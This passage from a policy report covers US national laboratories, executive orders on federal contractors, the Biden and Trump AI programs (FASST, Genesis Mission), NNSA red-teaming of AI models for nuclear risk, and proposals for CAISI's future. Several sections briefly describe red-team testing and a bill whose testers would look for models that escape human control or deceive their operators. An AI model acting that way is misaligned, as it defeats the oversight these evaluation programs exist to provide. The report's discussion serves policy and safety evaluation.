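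The White House reasonably argues in the order's introduction that officials need to work closely with contractors on sensitive matters without fear of disclosure. The argument applies especially well to an FFRDC, which has special access to government information. A confidential memo to the Air Force isn't obviously less sensitive because someone at RAND wrote it.

But the order lets the White House or the agency decide which of a contractor's communications are privileged, and the agency can then threaten the contractor's business. Arnold & Porter considers it unclear how far executive privilege extends to contractors. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "blatantly unlawful." Trump based the order on a federal property and purchasing law and on the common law, and the courts may have to decide whether either gives him this power.

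### Certifying diversity programs

Trump had already used contracts to influence how operators manage their staff. On January 21, 2025, he revoked President Johnson's 1965 order requiring federal contractors to practice affirmative action. His new order also required agencies to put two terms into every contract and grant, according to Mondaq's *Key Changes To Federal Contract And Grant Rules*.

Under the first term, a contractor or grant recipient certifies that it runs no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs that violate federal anti-discrimination law. Under the second, it agrees that obeying this law is "material" to the government's decision to pay it. The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Cases under the act often depend on whether a broken promise was material, and the second term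 makes this easier for the government to prove.

The certification covers only illegal programs, so an operator could in theory sign it and keep a lawful diversity office. But the administration may consider a program illegal even if the laboratory's lawyers think it is lawful. Closing the program does the operator little harm compared with a lawsuit over its federal payments.

In March 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14398, which requires federal contracts to include a clause against what it calls "racially discriminatory DEI activities." Contractors must cooperate with agencies' requests for information and report certain conduct by their subcontractors, according to *EO 14398 Imposes New DEI-Related Contract Clauses, Audit Rights, and FCA Risks* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. McDermott's *Executive Order 14398 imposes new DEI restrictions on Federal contractors* (2026) says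 agencies had to add the clause to existing contracts by July 24, 2026, with some discretion for contracts ending that year.

| | January 2025 order | Executive Order 14398 | Executive Order 14438 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Diversity programs | Diversity programs | Answers to Congress |
| Who must comply | Contractors and grant recipients | Contractors and subcontractors | Contractors and subcontractors |
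| How it reaches them | Terms in new contracts and grants | A clause in new and existing contracts | Notice from agencies, with guidance to follow |
| Main threat | False Claims Act lawsuits | The same, plus loss of contracts or exclusion from federal work | Loss of contracts or exclusion from federal work |

All three orders let a president influence contractors' conduct without changing any employee's civil service status. The diversity orders do this mainly by making operators fear lawsuits over their own programs. Executive Order 14438 gives officials more direct control, because once they see what Congress wants, they can tell an operator which communications to withhold.

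The January 2025 order applies to grants as well as contracts, so a cooperative agreement like UCAR's gives an operator less room to avoid it. In a message about his retirement, UCAR president Busalacchi listed setting up a diversity office among his achievements, "only to be forced to shut it down this year." He did not say which order or official had forced the closure. UCAR closed the office without a public fight comparable to its court case to keep its supercomputers.

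## Artificial intelligence programs at the national laboratories under Biden and Trump, 2023–2026

Trump's officials tried to break up NCAR and shrink the renewable energy laboratory, but like Biden's officials, they wanted the national laboratories to do more work on artificial intelligence (AI). The AI programs were larger after the change of president than before it, as defenders of contractor operation might have predicted. Their survival is weak evidence that contractor operation protects programs from political turnover, however, because presidents of both parties wanted this work, as they did with nuclear weapons.

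### AI at the laboratories under Biden

The laboratories' plans for AI predated both presidents' programs. In the summer of 2022, the Energy Department held workshops on how AI could help with science, energy and national security. The department's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023) reported the results.

Biden added deadlines and a concern with dangerous uses. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, which he signed on October 30, 2023, gave the energy secretary 270 days to plan tools and testing facilities for AI models. The tools had to show whether a model could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. The department also had to develop guardrails against those threats and consult AI companies and outside evaluators.

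In December 2023 the Department of Energy opened an Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies at headquarters to coordinate this work across its programs and laboratories. The office covered AI, biotechnology, microelectronics and quantum science. Its slides for a scientific advisory committee, *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), list model testing among the department's tasks under the order, along with AI tools for science, energy, climate and national security.

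The largest plan was Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced it on May 7, 2024. He asked his audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry," according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024).

Under the program, the department would prepare its scientific data for training AI, build more efficient supercomputers, train large scientific models, and apply them to problems such as batteries and cancer drugs. Robotic laboratories would eventually run experiments that the models designed and feed the results back into training. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) promised that the 40,000 scientists at the laboratories would be among the users.

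FASST never got the money it needed. Utility Dive reported that a bipartisan bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, but Congress did not pass it before Biden left office. In September 2024 the department still described the program as "proposed" and set a deadline of November 11, six days after the presidential election, for outside ideas.

### Testing AI models for nuclear dangers

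An AI model trained on millions of scientific papers might help someone build a nuclear weapon or spread radioactive material. Most outside testers cannot judge how serious that danger is, because they would have to compare the model's answers with classified weapons data. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have the clearances and knowledge to make that comparison.

A national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, divided the testing of new AI models between two departments (White House, 2024). The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risk, mainly through NNSA, and could run classified and unclassified tests. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for most other dangers.

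NNSA first had to arrange for companies to transfer their models securely to its testing facilities. Testers would then run automated sets of questions on a model, and experts would try by hand to draw out dangerous answers, a practice called red-teaming. Where appropriate, they would repeat the tests after giving the model extra training, since a hostile user might do the same.

The department had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It would report to the president at least once a year on its findings, whether any problems needed fixing, and whether the tests were good enough. It also had to set up a pilot project for classified tests of chemical and biological risks.

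The Department of Energy presented these duties as an extension of its existing AI work, including FASST, in its announcement *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

The program was vulnerable to the change of administration because Trump's appointees would be in charge for all three deadlines. NNSA had until February 21, 2025 (120 days) to develop the testing capability, until April 22 (180 days) to complete initial evaluations and until July 21 (270 days) to deliver the first report.

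The memorandum also gave the testers less independence than the laboratory directors have in their yearly stockpile reports. The department itself would send the AI reports to the president through the national security adviser, and no rule prohibited softening a laboratory's findings.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed another order to remove what he saw as barriers to American leadership in AI. A memo by the House Republican Policy Committee describes the second order's purpose as revoking or revising Biden's "burdensome requirements" on developing and using AI.

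On November 24, 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up research with AI. McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics that the department's stated aim was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Trump compared the effort with the Manhattan Project.

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a single platform that would connect the laboratories' supercomputers with commercial cloud computing and federal scientific data. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and run AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The platform would also control automated experiments. This closely resembles the FASST plan, although Trump's order does not mention it.

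Political appointees direct the program. The energy secretary sets its priorities and could choose a "senior political appointee" to run it day to day, while the president's science adviser provides general leadership. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, became its director. Each year the secretary must update the list of scientific problems to match, among other things, the administration's research priorities.

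### Money and laboratory teams

The department announced more than $320 million for Genesis in December 2025. Two months later it published 26 scientific and technical problems for the program to work on, including fusion energy, microelectronics, the power grid and the use of old nuclear data, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*. In March 2026 it invited teams to apply for another $293 million, according to Edwards's *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (2026).

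Responses came from all 50 states, and the department chose nearly 300 projects on July 22, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (Department of Energy, 2026). In October it awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects. The department also announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

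The laboratories had to share this money. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists MIT, Harvard and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems among the leaders of the 12 projects. Fermilab leads a team designing chips that can survive radiation and extreme cold, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads another that is building software to design and run particle accelerators.

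Idaho National Laboratory had earlier won $60 million over three years for Prometheus, a project to speed up the design, licensing and construction of nuclear reactors. Its partners include Oak Ridge, Argonne, Sandia and more than 20 companies. One of those companies, HiddenLayer (2026), said in a press release that the money was subject to appropriations, so Congress could still cut it off.

In July the department still described discovery as "AI-driven", but by October it had replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in much of its publicity. The Berkeley and Fermilab projects would presumably involve the same work under either term.

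### Agreements with AI companies, and new computers

In December 2025 the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, Edwards reported. In a talk covered by Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), Gil also named Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker AMD as partners. He said the faster research he wanted would depend on access to the technology companies' large AI computers.

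The department then created a consortium of laboratories, companies and universities to arrange joint projects and help members complete agreements. TechWerx, an outside organization, administers it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium*. Biden's officials had also planned partnerships with companies, so what changed was mainly their scale and speed.

Even the weapons program now depends partly on commercial technology. In July 2026 NNSA approved its first cloud system for secret nuclear weapons data, which it uses with Amazon Web Services. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said the weapons program had been the leading customer for powerful computers for three decades, but companies now invest far more in AI. "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace," he said, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis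 Mission*.

These partnerships could help a laboratory's research but also weaken its independence. When the department signs the agreement, a laboratory's access to a company's models may depend on a deal that its operator did not make and cannot renew. A scientist could then lose an essential tool even if her job and her project's budget stayed the same.

The government is also adding its own computers. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory is contributing two new systems, Discovery and Lux. They support the American Science Cloud, a shared computing service for the program.

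### Genesis in December 2026

Trump's order required the department to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one of its chosen problems by August 21, 2026. In a February interview for FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil had promised "quite a lot of results this year" on computers and software. It is unclear how much of the platform worked by the deadline. The first annual report to the president was due on November 24.

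The main dispute at the end of 2026 was over whether headquarters was paying for Genesis with money from other science programs. Researchers had reason to worry that it was, but Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the reports are right, some of the money may have come from physics research that has nothing to do with AI.

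### What carried over from Biden to Trump

The table compares the main parts of the two programs, with a document for each side.

| Item | Under Biden | Under Trump | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program name | FASST (Department of Energy, July 2024) | Genesis Mission (White House, November 2025) | Renamed, with a similar plan |
| Headquarters office | Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (Department of Energy, September 2024) | Under secretary for science (Department of Energy, October 2026) | Continued under a different lead |
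| Funding | $2.4 billion a year in a bill that did not pass (Utility Dive) | More than $320 million announced in December 2025 (ExecutiveGov) | Enlarged, from a proposal to actual money |
| Laboratory teams | All 17 national laboratories (Department of Energy, July 2024) | All 17, with Berkeley and Fermilab leading large projects (Jamison; Department of Energy, October 2026) | Continued |
| Computers | Planned AI supercomputers (Department of Energy, September 2024) | Discovery and Lux at Oak Ridge (Jamison) | Enlarged, from a general plan to named machines |

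None of the five items clearly ended, but some of these judgments are firmer than others. The funding row compares a proposal with announced spending, and the $320 million announced is about 13% of what the failed bill would have authorized for a single year. The laboratories were already doing AI research with money from their ordinary budgets before Genesis began.

The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the program's official page, is in the under secretary's section of the department's website. The change at headquarters may go beyond where the program is housed, since it is unclear whether the older office still exists. Unlike the laboratories' AI teams, that office's federal employees had no contractor to keep employing them, so it would be useful to compare what happened to the two groups.

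There is little evidence on those teams because the documents name laboratories rather than people. Berkeley's accelerator team was already working on Genesis by January 2026 and won one of the larger awards that October, which suggests some stability within Trump's term. Only staff lists could show how many of the scientists who worked on AI in 2024 were still doing so in 2026.

### Model testing, safety and climate

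The two administrations agreed less about what could go wrong with AI and about which problems it should solve.

Trump's revocation of the 2023 order ended its requirement that the Energy Department build tools to detect dangerous models, but did not automatically cancel the 2024 memorandum. It is unclear whether the memorandum's reporting duties still applied in December 2026. The nuclear work did not stop at once, and in August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had developed a filter to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Much of the testing is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has grown or shrunk.

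Other kinds of testing continued publicly. In April 2026, Livermore and the department's energy security office launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed. Utilities and other users can upload a model, attack it, measure how easily it leaks sensitive data or behaves unsafely, and compare it with other models, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

Mjölnir does part of what Biden's order called for, since the order covered threats to energy and critical infrastructure. It tests whether an attacker could make a utility's model fail, whereas NNSA's tests check whether a model that works properly could help an attacker build a nuclear bomb.

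The planning documents also differ on AI safety. FASST's planners made "safe, secure, trustworthy" models one of its main parts and wanted to study how large AI systems behave as they grow. Trump's Genesis order sets detailed requirements for protecting data, checking users and securing computers, but it doesn't require testing whether the program's own models could help someone cause serious harm. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, said Genesis's work in fields such as biotechnology raises safety questions that call for updated oversight.

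Gil's teams attack their own platform to find weaknesses, which he said they had done since the program began. This protects the platform from thieves and saboteurs, but it would not necessarily reveal whether a legitimate user could get dangerous biological advice from it.

Biden's officials listed climate, energy and national security as purposes of the department's AI work, but climate is no longer an official purpose under Trump. Trump's order names six priority fields: manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and microelectronics. Some research that could reduce emissions still gets money under other headings. The October awards funded one project on geothermal energy and another on fusion, both energy sources that Trump's officials support.

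### Agreement or insulation?

The continuity in the table may mean that contractor operation protected the laboratories' AI work from the new administration, or that the new administration wanted the work to continue. The second explanation is simpler, since Trump's officials expanded the work, gave it a grander name and put a senior appointee in charge.

Even the survival of some safety testing fits this explanation. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing body, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for national security risks before release, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The administration evidently wanted such tests, so its leaders did not have to be persuaded to tolerate NNSA's similar work.

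Research that the new leaders disliked would be a better test. If the contracts protect the laboratories' agenda, AI projects on climate should have kept most of their people and money after January 2025. Otherwise, those projects should have shrunk while fusion and microelectronics grew. Official priorities shifted in that direction, but they do not show what happened inside each laboratory. A team could have kept its atmospheric model and described it in a new proposal as a tool for protecting the power grid.

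Budget and staffing records for individual projects from 2024 to 2026 would help to settle whether contractor operation protected them from political turnover. The most convincing case would be a project that still had its staff a year after an appointee asked the laboratory to stop it and the operator refused. The record of the request matters because a small project can also survive when nobody in Washington has noticed it.

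The National Energy Technology Laboratory is also part of Genesis but is federally staffed, so its AI teams can be compared with similar teams at the contractor-run Pacific Northwest and Idaho laboratories. If its teams lost many more people after the 2025 resignation offers than those teams did, contractor employment may have given some protection, even in a field the president favored.

The laboratories may also have helped create the agreement between the two administrations. Their scientists had data, computers and experimental equipment suited to AI research before Biden signed his order, and both presidents ended up with similar plans for using them. Laboratory managers or career staff at headquarters could have offered much the same program to each set of officials. Such influence over the agenda lasts only as long as new leaders find the offer attractive.

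Genesis has little legal protection. Congress can refuse to fund it, and a later president can revoke Trump's order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. The order gives no one the right to enforce it against the government in court, so a laboratory's operator could not sue to keep the program going. If the president who takes office in January 2029 opposes Genesis, the laboratories' AI teams would face pressure that they did not face when the administration changed in 2025.

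## Proposals to put government AI evaluation in a contractor-run center, 2023–2026

Contractors at the weapons laboratories test AI models for nuclear dangers, but a small office of federal employees in the Commerce Department does most other federal testing. That office has had three names since 2023 and lost two directors within about three months in 2026. One proposal would move much of its work to a new contractor-run center, mainly to make it easier to hire and pay experts. Officials turned to contractors in the 1940s for the same reason.

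### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute was to assess the risks of AI, publish safety benchmarks, and bring companies and researchers together.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his complaint that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations." The new mandate stressed competitiveness and foreign threats. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with AI companies, run unclassified tests for national security risks, and look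 for hidden flaws in foreign systems.

Much of the daily work continued. Two people familiar with CAISI told the AI news site Transformer that the center was still testing the most advanced models, as it had under Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). CAISI's staff included Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend.

CAISI received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, raised its 2026 budget to about $15 million. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned it. Transformer reported that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding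 and more than three times its staff. The British institute is also a government office, so CAISI's weakness may be due more to its budget than to who employs its staff.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. It did so after realizing that he had worked for the AI company Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. Fall resigned that July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

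In May the Commerce Department removed from its website a section about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. In August Congress began asking why.

By November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. The center had no permanent director, and its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered agencies in September to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence."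 The main proposals for the center's future still call it CAISI.

### What a contractor could have prevented

A contractor could not have obtained a larger budget from Congress or prevented the name changes. The renewable energy laboratory was renamed even though a contractor runs it. The new mandate might have taken longer, because Commerce would have had to publish a notice and ask for comments if the mandate changed a center's basic purpose. But a mission as broad as "AI evaluation" would have covered both Biden's priorities and Trump's.

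Burns might have lasted longer at a contractor-run center. The contractor would have employed him, so the White House could not have dismissed him directly. Commerce could still have vetoed his appointment, if the contract gave it that power, or pressed the contractor to replace him. If pressed, the contractor would have had to decide whether keeping him was worth a dispute with its only customer.

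Contractor status alone would probably not have kept CAISI's assessments public. The contractor-run National Renewable Energy Laboratory gave in to pressure over its power grid study, which was less sensitive than the assessments.

A contractor would not have had more influence over decisions either. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, apparently only days after CAISI had tested the model concerned. Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Officials and companies have no legal duty to act on CAISI's results, and they would have no duty to act on a contractor's unless Congress created one.

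### A new laboratory, or the ones that exist

The most detailed plan for a contractor-run center comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory. The laboratory would study how to measure AI models, test them for security risks, and advise officials on technical standards and export controls, but it would have no power over companies.

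The smaller version in the proposal, a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The full version would be modeled on the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. IFP estimates the full cost of one federal AI specialist at about $350,000 a year, so $130 million would pay for only about 370 specialists and leave nothing for computers.

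Other proposals would place the work in the Energy Department, whose contractor-run laboratories already have cleared scientists and supercomputers. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create an evaluation program there within 90 days. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

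The senators said they proposed the program because Congress needs test results before it decides how to regulate AI. Testers would look for signs that a model could escape human control, deceive its operators or help an enemy build weapons. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and would update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill doesn't name a laboratory, an operator or a funding source, but the Energy Department would probably use Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia for much of the classified testing.

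The Department of Energy AI Act of July 2024, a failed bill to fund Biden's FASST program, would also have required the department to evaluate AI risks, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*. The BRIDGE AI Act, a more modest House bill, would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recruit specialists from national laboratories, FFRDCs, universities and companies for a pilot program, according to Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

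| Proposal | Responsible agency | Who would do the work | Power over AI companies | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory | Commerce | A new FFRDC, operator not chosen | None | Tens of millions to about $130 million a year |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | Not specified | Mandatory testing and fines | Not specified |
| Department of Energy AI Act | Energy | A program within the department | Little, since it applied mainly to government | $2.4 billion a year for all AI work |
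| BRIDGE AI Act | Homeland Security | Federal agency with recruited specialists | None reported | Not reported |

None of these proposals names MITRE or RAND to do the work, but an agency could give either one the work without a new law if it fit an existing center's mission. FedScoop's *Institute for Defense Analyses expected to support National AI Advisory Committee* reports that NIST once planned to have the institute, which runs three FFRDCs, support a federal advisory committee on AI if no company could do the job.

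Using existing laboratories would be quicker than building a new one, but the Genesis Mission has given them ties to AI companies. A laboratory that relied on a company's model for its research would find it awkward to report that the model was dangerous.

### Creating the center and choosing an operator

Commerce has created an FFRDC before, for cybersecurity. NIST published the first of three notices on April 22, 2013, and the last in July. It invited possible operators to an industry day in January 2014, according to NIST's *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE)*. On September 24, 2014, 17 months after the first notice, NIST gave MITRE the contract, with first tasks worth about $29 million. MITRE (2024) announced that NIST renewed the contract in October 2024 and that it now runs through 2029.

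A new AI laboratory would follow much the same course. Commerce would have to show that existing sources could not do the work, wait for comments, have the White House purchasing office review the plan, and open the contract to competing bids. If it published its first notice in January 2027 and moved at the 2013 pace, an operator would start in about June 2028, seven months before the next president took office. A five-year agreement would last until mid-2033.

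Critics can fairly call this too slow, since several generations of AI models could appear before the laboratory tested its first one. FAS accepts that 18 months is a long time in AI and proposes the small prototype to show results sooner. CAISI could also keep testing in the meantime, or Commerce could order some work from its cybersecurity center. Both options depend on officials wanting the tests, and each would weaken the case for a new center.

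The Software Engineering Institute, the cybersecurity center and several national laboratories already do research on AI, which could weaken that case. FAS replies that the institute serves the military, the cybersecurity center studies security, and the laboratories mainly use AI to make scientific discoveries, so none provides the broad evaluations Commerce needs. This is mostly right, but it plays down the weapons laboratories' testing of models for nuclear risks.

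The operator could be a university or a nonprofit. A large AI developer could not plausibly qualify, because the rules require the operator to be free of organizational conflicts of interest. But a nonprofit that tests models may receive computing credits or fees from the companies it would evaluate, and its researchers may own shares in them. FAS mentions share ownership as an obstacle to hiring top researchers into government. An FFRDC could remove that obstacle, but this could allow the conflicts of interest that government restrictions on share ownership are meant to prevent.

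Disclosure and recusal are the usual safeguards against conflicts of interest, and Commerce could write both into the sponsoring agreement. It could also require testers to sell their shares in AI companies and bar the operator from selling services to developers. A former Anthropic employee could then lead the center but take no part in judging Anthropic's models for a year or two. Strict rules would shrink the pool of recruits, and someone in government would have to enforce them.

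### Pay, model data and the loss of federal experts

According to FAS, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the federal pay limit, and senior researchers receive at least five times the limit. At the 2025 limit, those multiples are roughly $390,000 and $976,000. The government caps the pay it reimburses to contractors, so the laboratory could match the offer to a new PhD but would fall well short of the offer to a leading researcher.

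FAS expects some researchers to accept less money for the freedom to choose important problems and publish their work. This is plausible because some have left companies for universities at much lower pay. But the argument depends on that freedom, which an FFRDC does not automatically have. A researcher who watched the administration stop CAISI's reports would want a right to publish in the contract before giving up a company salary.

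FFRDC status would let the laboratory receive trade secrets from the government and companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine, NIST in 2013 called an FFRDC the most effective way for its cybersecurity center to work with private firms. But the status doesn't oblige companies to share their secrets. CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, as is the framework in Trump's order of June 2, 2026, under which developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. New agreements would have to name the contractor as an approved recipient and specify what it could keep.

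Model weights are the hardest case because whoever steals them can run the model. A second FAS memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes a test facility cut off from the internet and able to resist a foreign government's hackers. The facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than companies use to train a model, but would take a long time to build. Until it was built, the laboratory could test models on the developers' computers, but the developers could see what the testers were doing. CAISI has also worked with OpenMined on software that lets evaluators run tests while the model and the test data stay with their owners.

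A laboratory that pays well might hire away the staff of the office that is supposed to supervise it. The rules require a sponsor to have enough expertise to judge its center's work, a condition the Bell Report set out in 1962. FAS would give that job to CAISI, but the laboratory would recruit from the same small group of specialists and could offer them far more money. On present budgets, the full version of the laboratory would spend almost nine times as much as CAISI.

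The proposal would address this by expanding CAISI at the same time and having CAISI and the laboratory exchange staff. That would work only if Congress paid for both. If money were scarce, officials would have a reason to fund the laboratory first, because it would do the visible work. CAISI could then end up approving tests it no longer understood.

### How a hostile administration could redirect or end it

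A commerce secretary who disliked the laboratory's work could change which tasks the government orders without changing the laboratory's mission. NIST's contract with MITRE does not fix the amount of work in advance, so the agency orders tasks as it needs them. Under a similar contract, the secretary could stop ordering tests of American models and pay only for tests of Chinese ones. Both kinds of test would fit a mission of AI evaluation, so there would be no public notice of the change and no clear decision to challenge.

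The secretary could also require officials to approve reports before publication or remove the contractor from the agreements that gave it access to models. To end the laboratory, the department would either follow the steps for closing any FFRDC or let the laboratory's agreement expire in 2033.

The proposal adds to this risk by presenting the laboratory as a way to carry out the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. That is a sensible way to win support from the officials who would have to create the laboratory, but a president elected in 2028 on a different policy could say that its purpose had expired. A mission written around measurement, with no reference to one administration's plan, would be easier to defend.

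Contractor operation might also make it harder for the public to find out about political pressure. The Freedom of Information Act covers records that federal agencies hold or control, so it might not cover an operator's internal drafts. Under Executive Order 14438, the White House would also learn immediately of any inquiry from Congress. Defenders of the design can answer that CAISI stopped publishing even though it is an ordinary federal office, and that the public's ability to request its records has not brought the assessments back.

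### A larger CAISI, a foundation or a statute

The second memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the testers in the civil service. An enlarged "CAISI+" would have 80 to 150 technical staff, special hiring powers and an operating budget of $67 million to $155 million a year. Building work would cost another $155 million to $275 million. This design would keep expertise inside government and avoid the search for an operator. Special pay rules, like those OPM approved for some national security posts, could narrow the salary gap, but the director would remain as easy to remove as Burns was.

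A foundation attached to NIST would solve a smaller problem. The EPIC Act, which members of Congress have introduced twice, would create a nonprofit to raise money from companies and philanthropists for NIST's work. It could pay for fellowships and joint projects with industry. IFP supports the idea but says CAISI would still need money from Congress for its main work. Gifts from AI developers would raise doubts about tests of their models, so a careful foundation would not use that money for evaluation.

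A law establishing CAISI would do more to keep it in existence. The House Science Committee advanced such a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI needed closer to $100 million and offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more resources and said the government struggled to recruit the experts it needed.

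The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to other departments, including Energy, because Commerce's duty to promote business can conflict with testing companies' products. By mid-September the bill had not reached the House floor. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped to combine it with other bills for a vote in December. It is unclear whether that vote took place.

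| Form | Who employs the testers | Pay above the usual federal limit? | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger CAISI | Commerce | With special authority | Commerce or the president |
| CAISI with its own statute | Commerce | With special authority | Congress |
| Foundation | Itself, mainly for fellowships | Yes | Congress, or donors who stop giving |
| New FFRDC | The operator | Yes, within reimbursement limits | Commerce |

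Congress could combine a statute with contractor operation, as it did in a 2002 law that authorized the Department of Homeland Security to set up research centers. If a statute created an AI laboratory and left its operation to a contractor, a commerce secretary could not simply abolish the laboratory but could still send it very little work.

Some members of Congress want mandatory reviews by a federal agency instead. In November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. Gottheimer argued that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His criticism is fair for most private testing groups but not for the weapons laboratories. It would apply to a new FFRDC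 at first, while its staff waited for clearances.

### Features that would protect findings

Whether the government or a contractor employs the testers affects their job security more than it affects the release of their findings outside government, which depends on the terms that Congress or the sponsor writes.

Multiyear funds would help a center survive one hostile budget request. The memo on CAISI+ recommends a five-year authorization with its own budget line, which would make it harder for officials to spend the money elsewhere. But an authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. An agency can also withhold orders from a center that has secure funding.

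Having several sponsors would give the center more than one source of work. If Commerce lost interest, Energy or Defense could still order tests, much as other customers gave RAND work in the 1960s. The arrangement would offer less protection against the White House, because the same president appoints all the secretaries involved.

A duty to publish would directly address what happened to CAISI in June 2026. A law could require the center to release an unclassified summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days. Officials could remove only classified facts, trade secrets and instructions for an attack, and would have to record a reason for each cut. Companies might then refuse to submit their models voluntarily, for fear of a bad public result. Mandatory access, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would end their ability to refuse, but it would also make the research program part of a regulatory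 system and a bigger political target.

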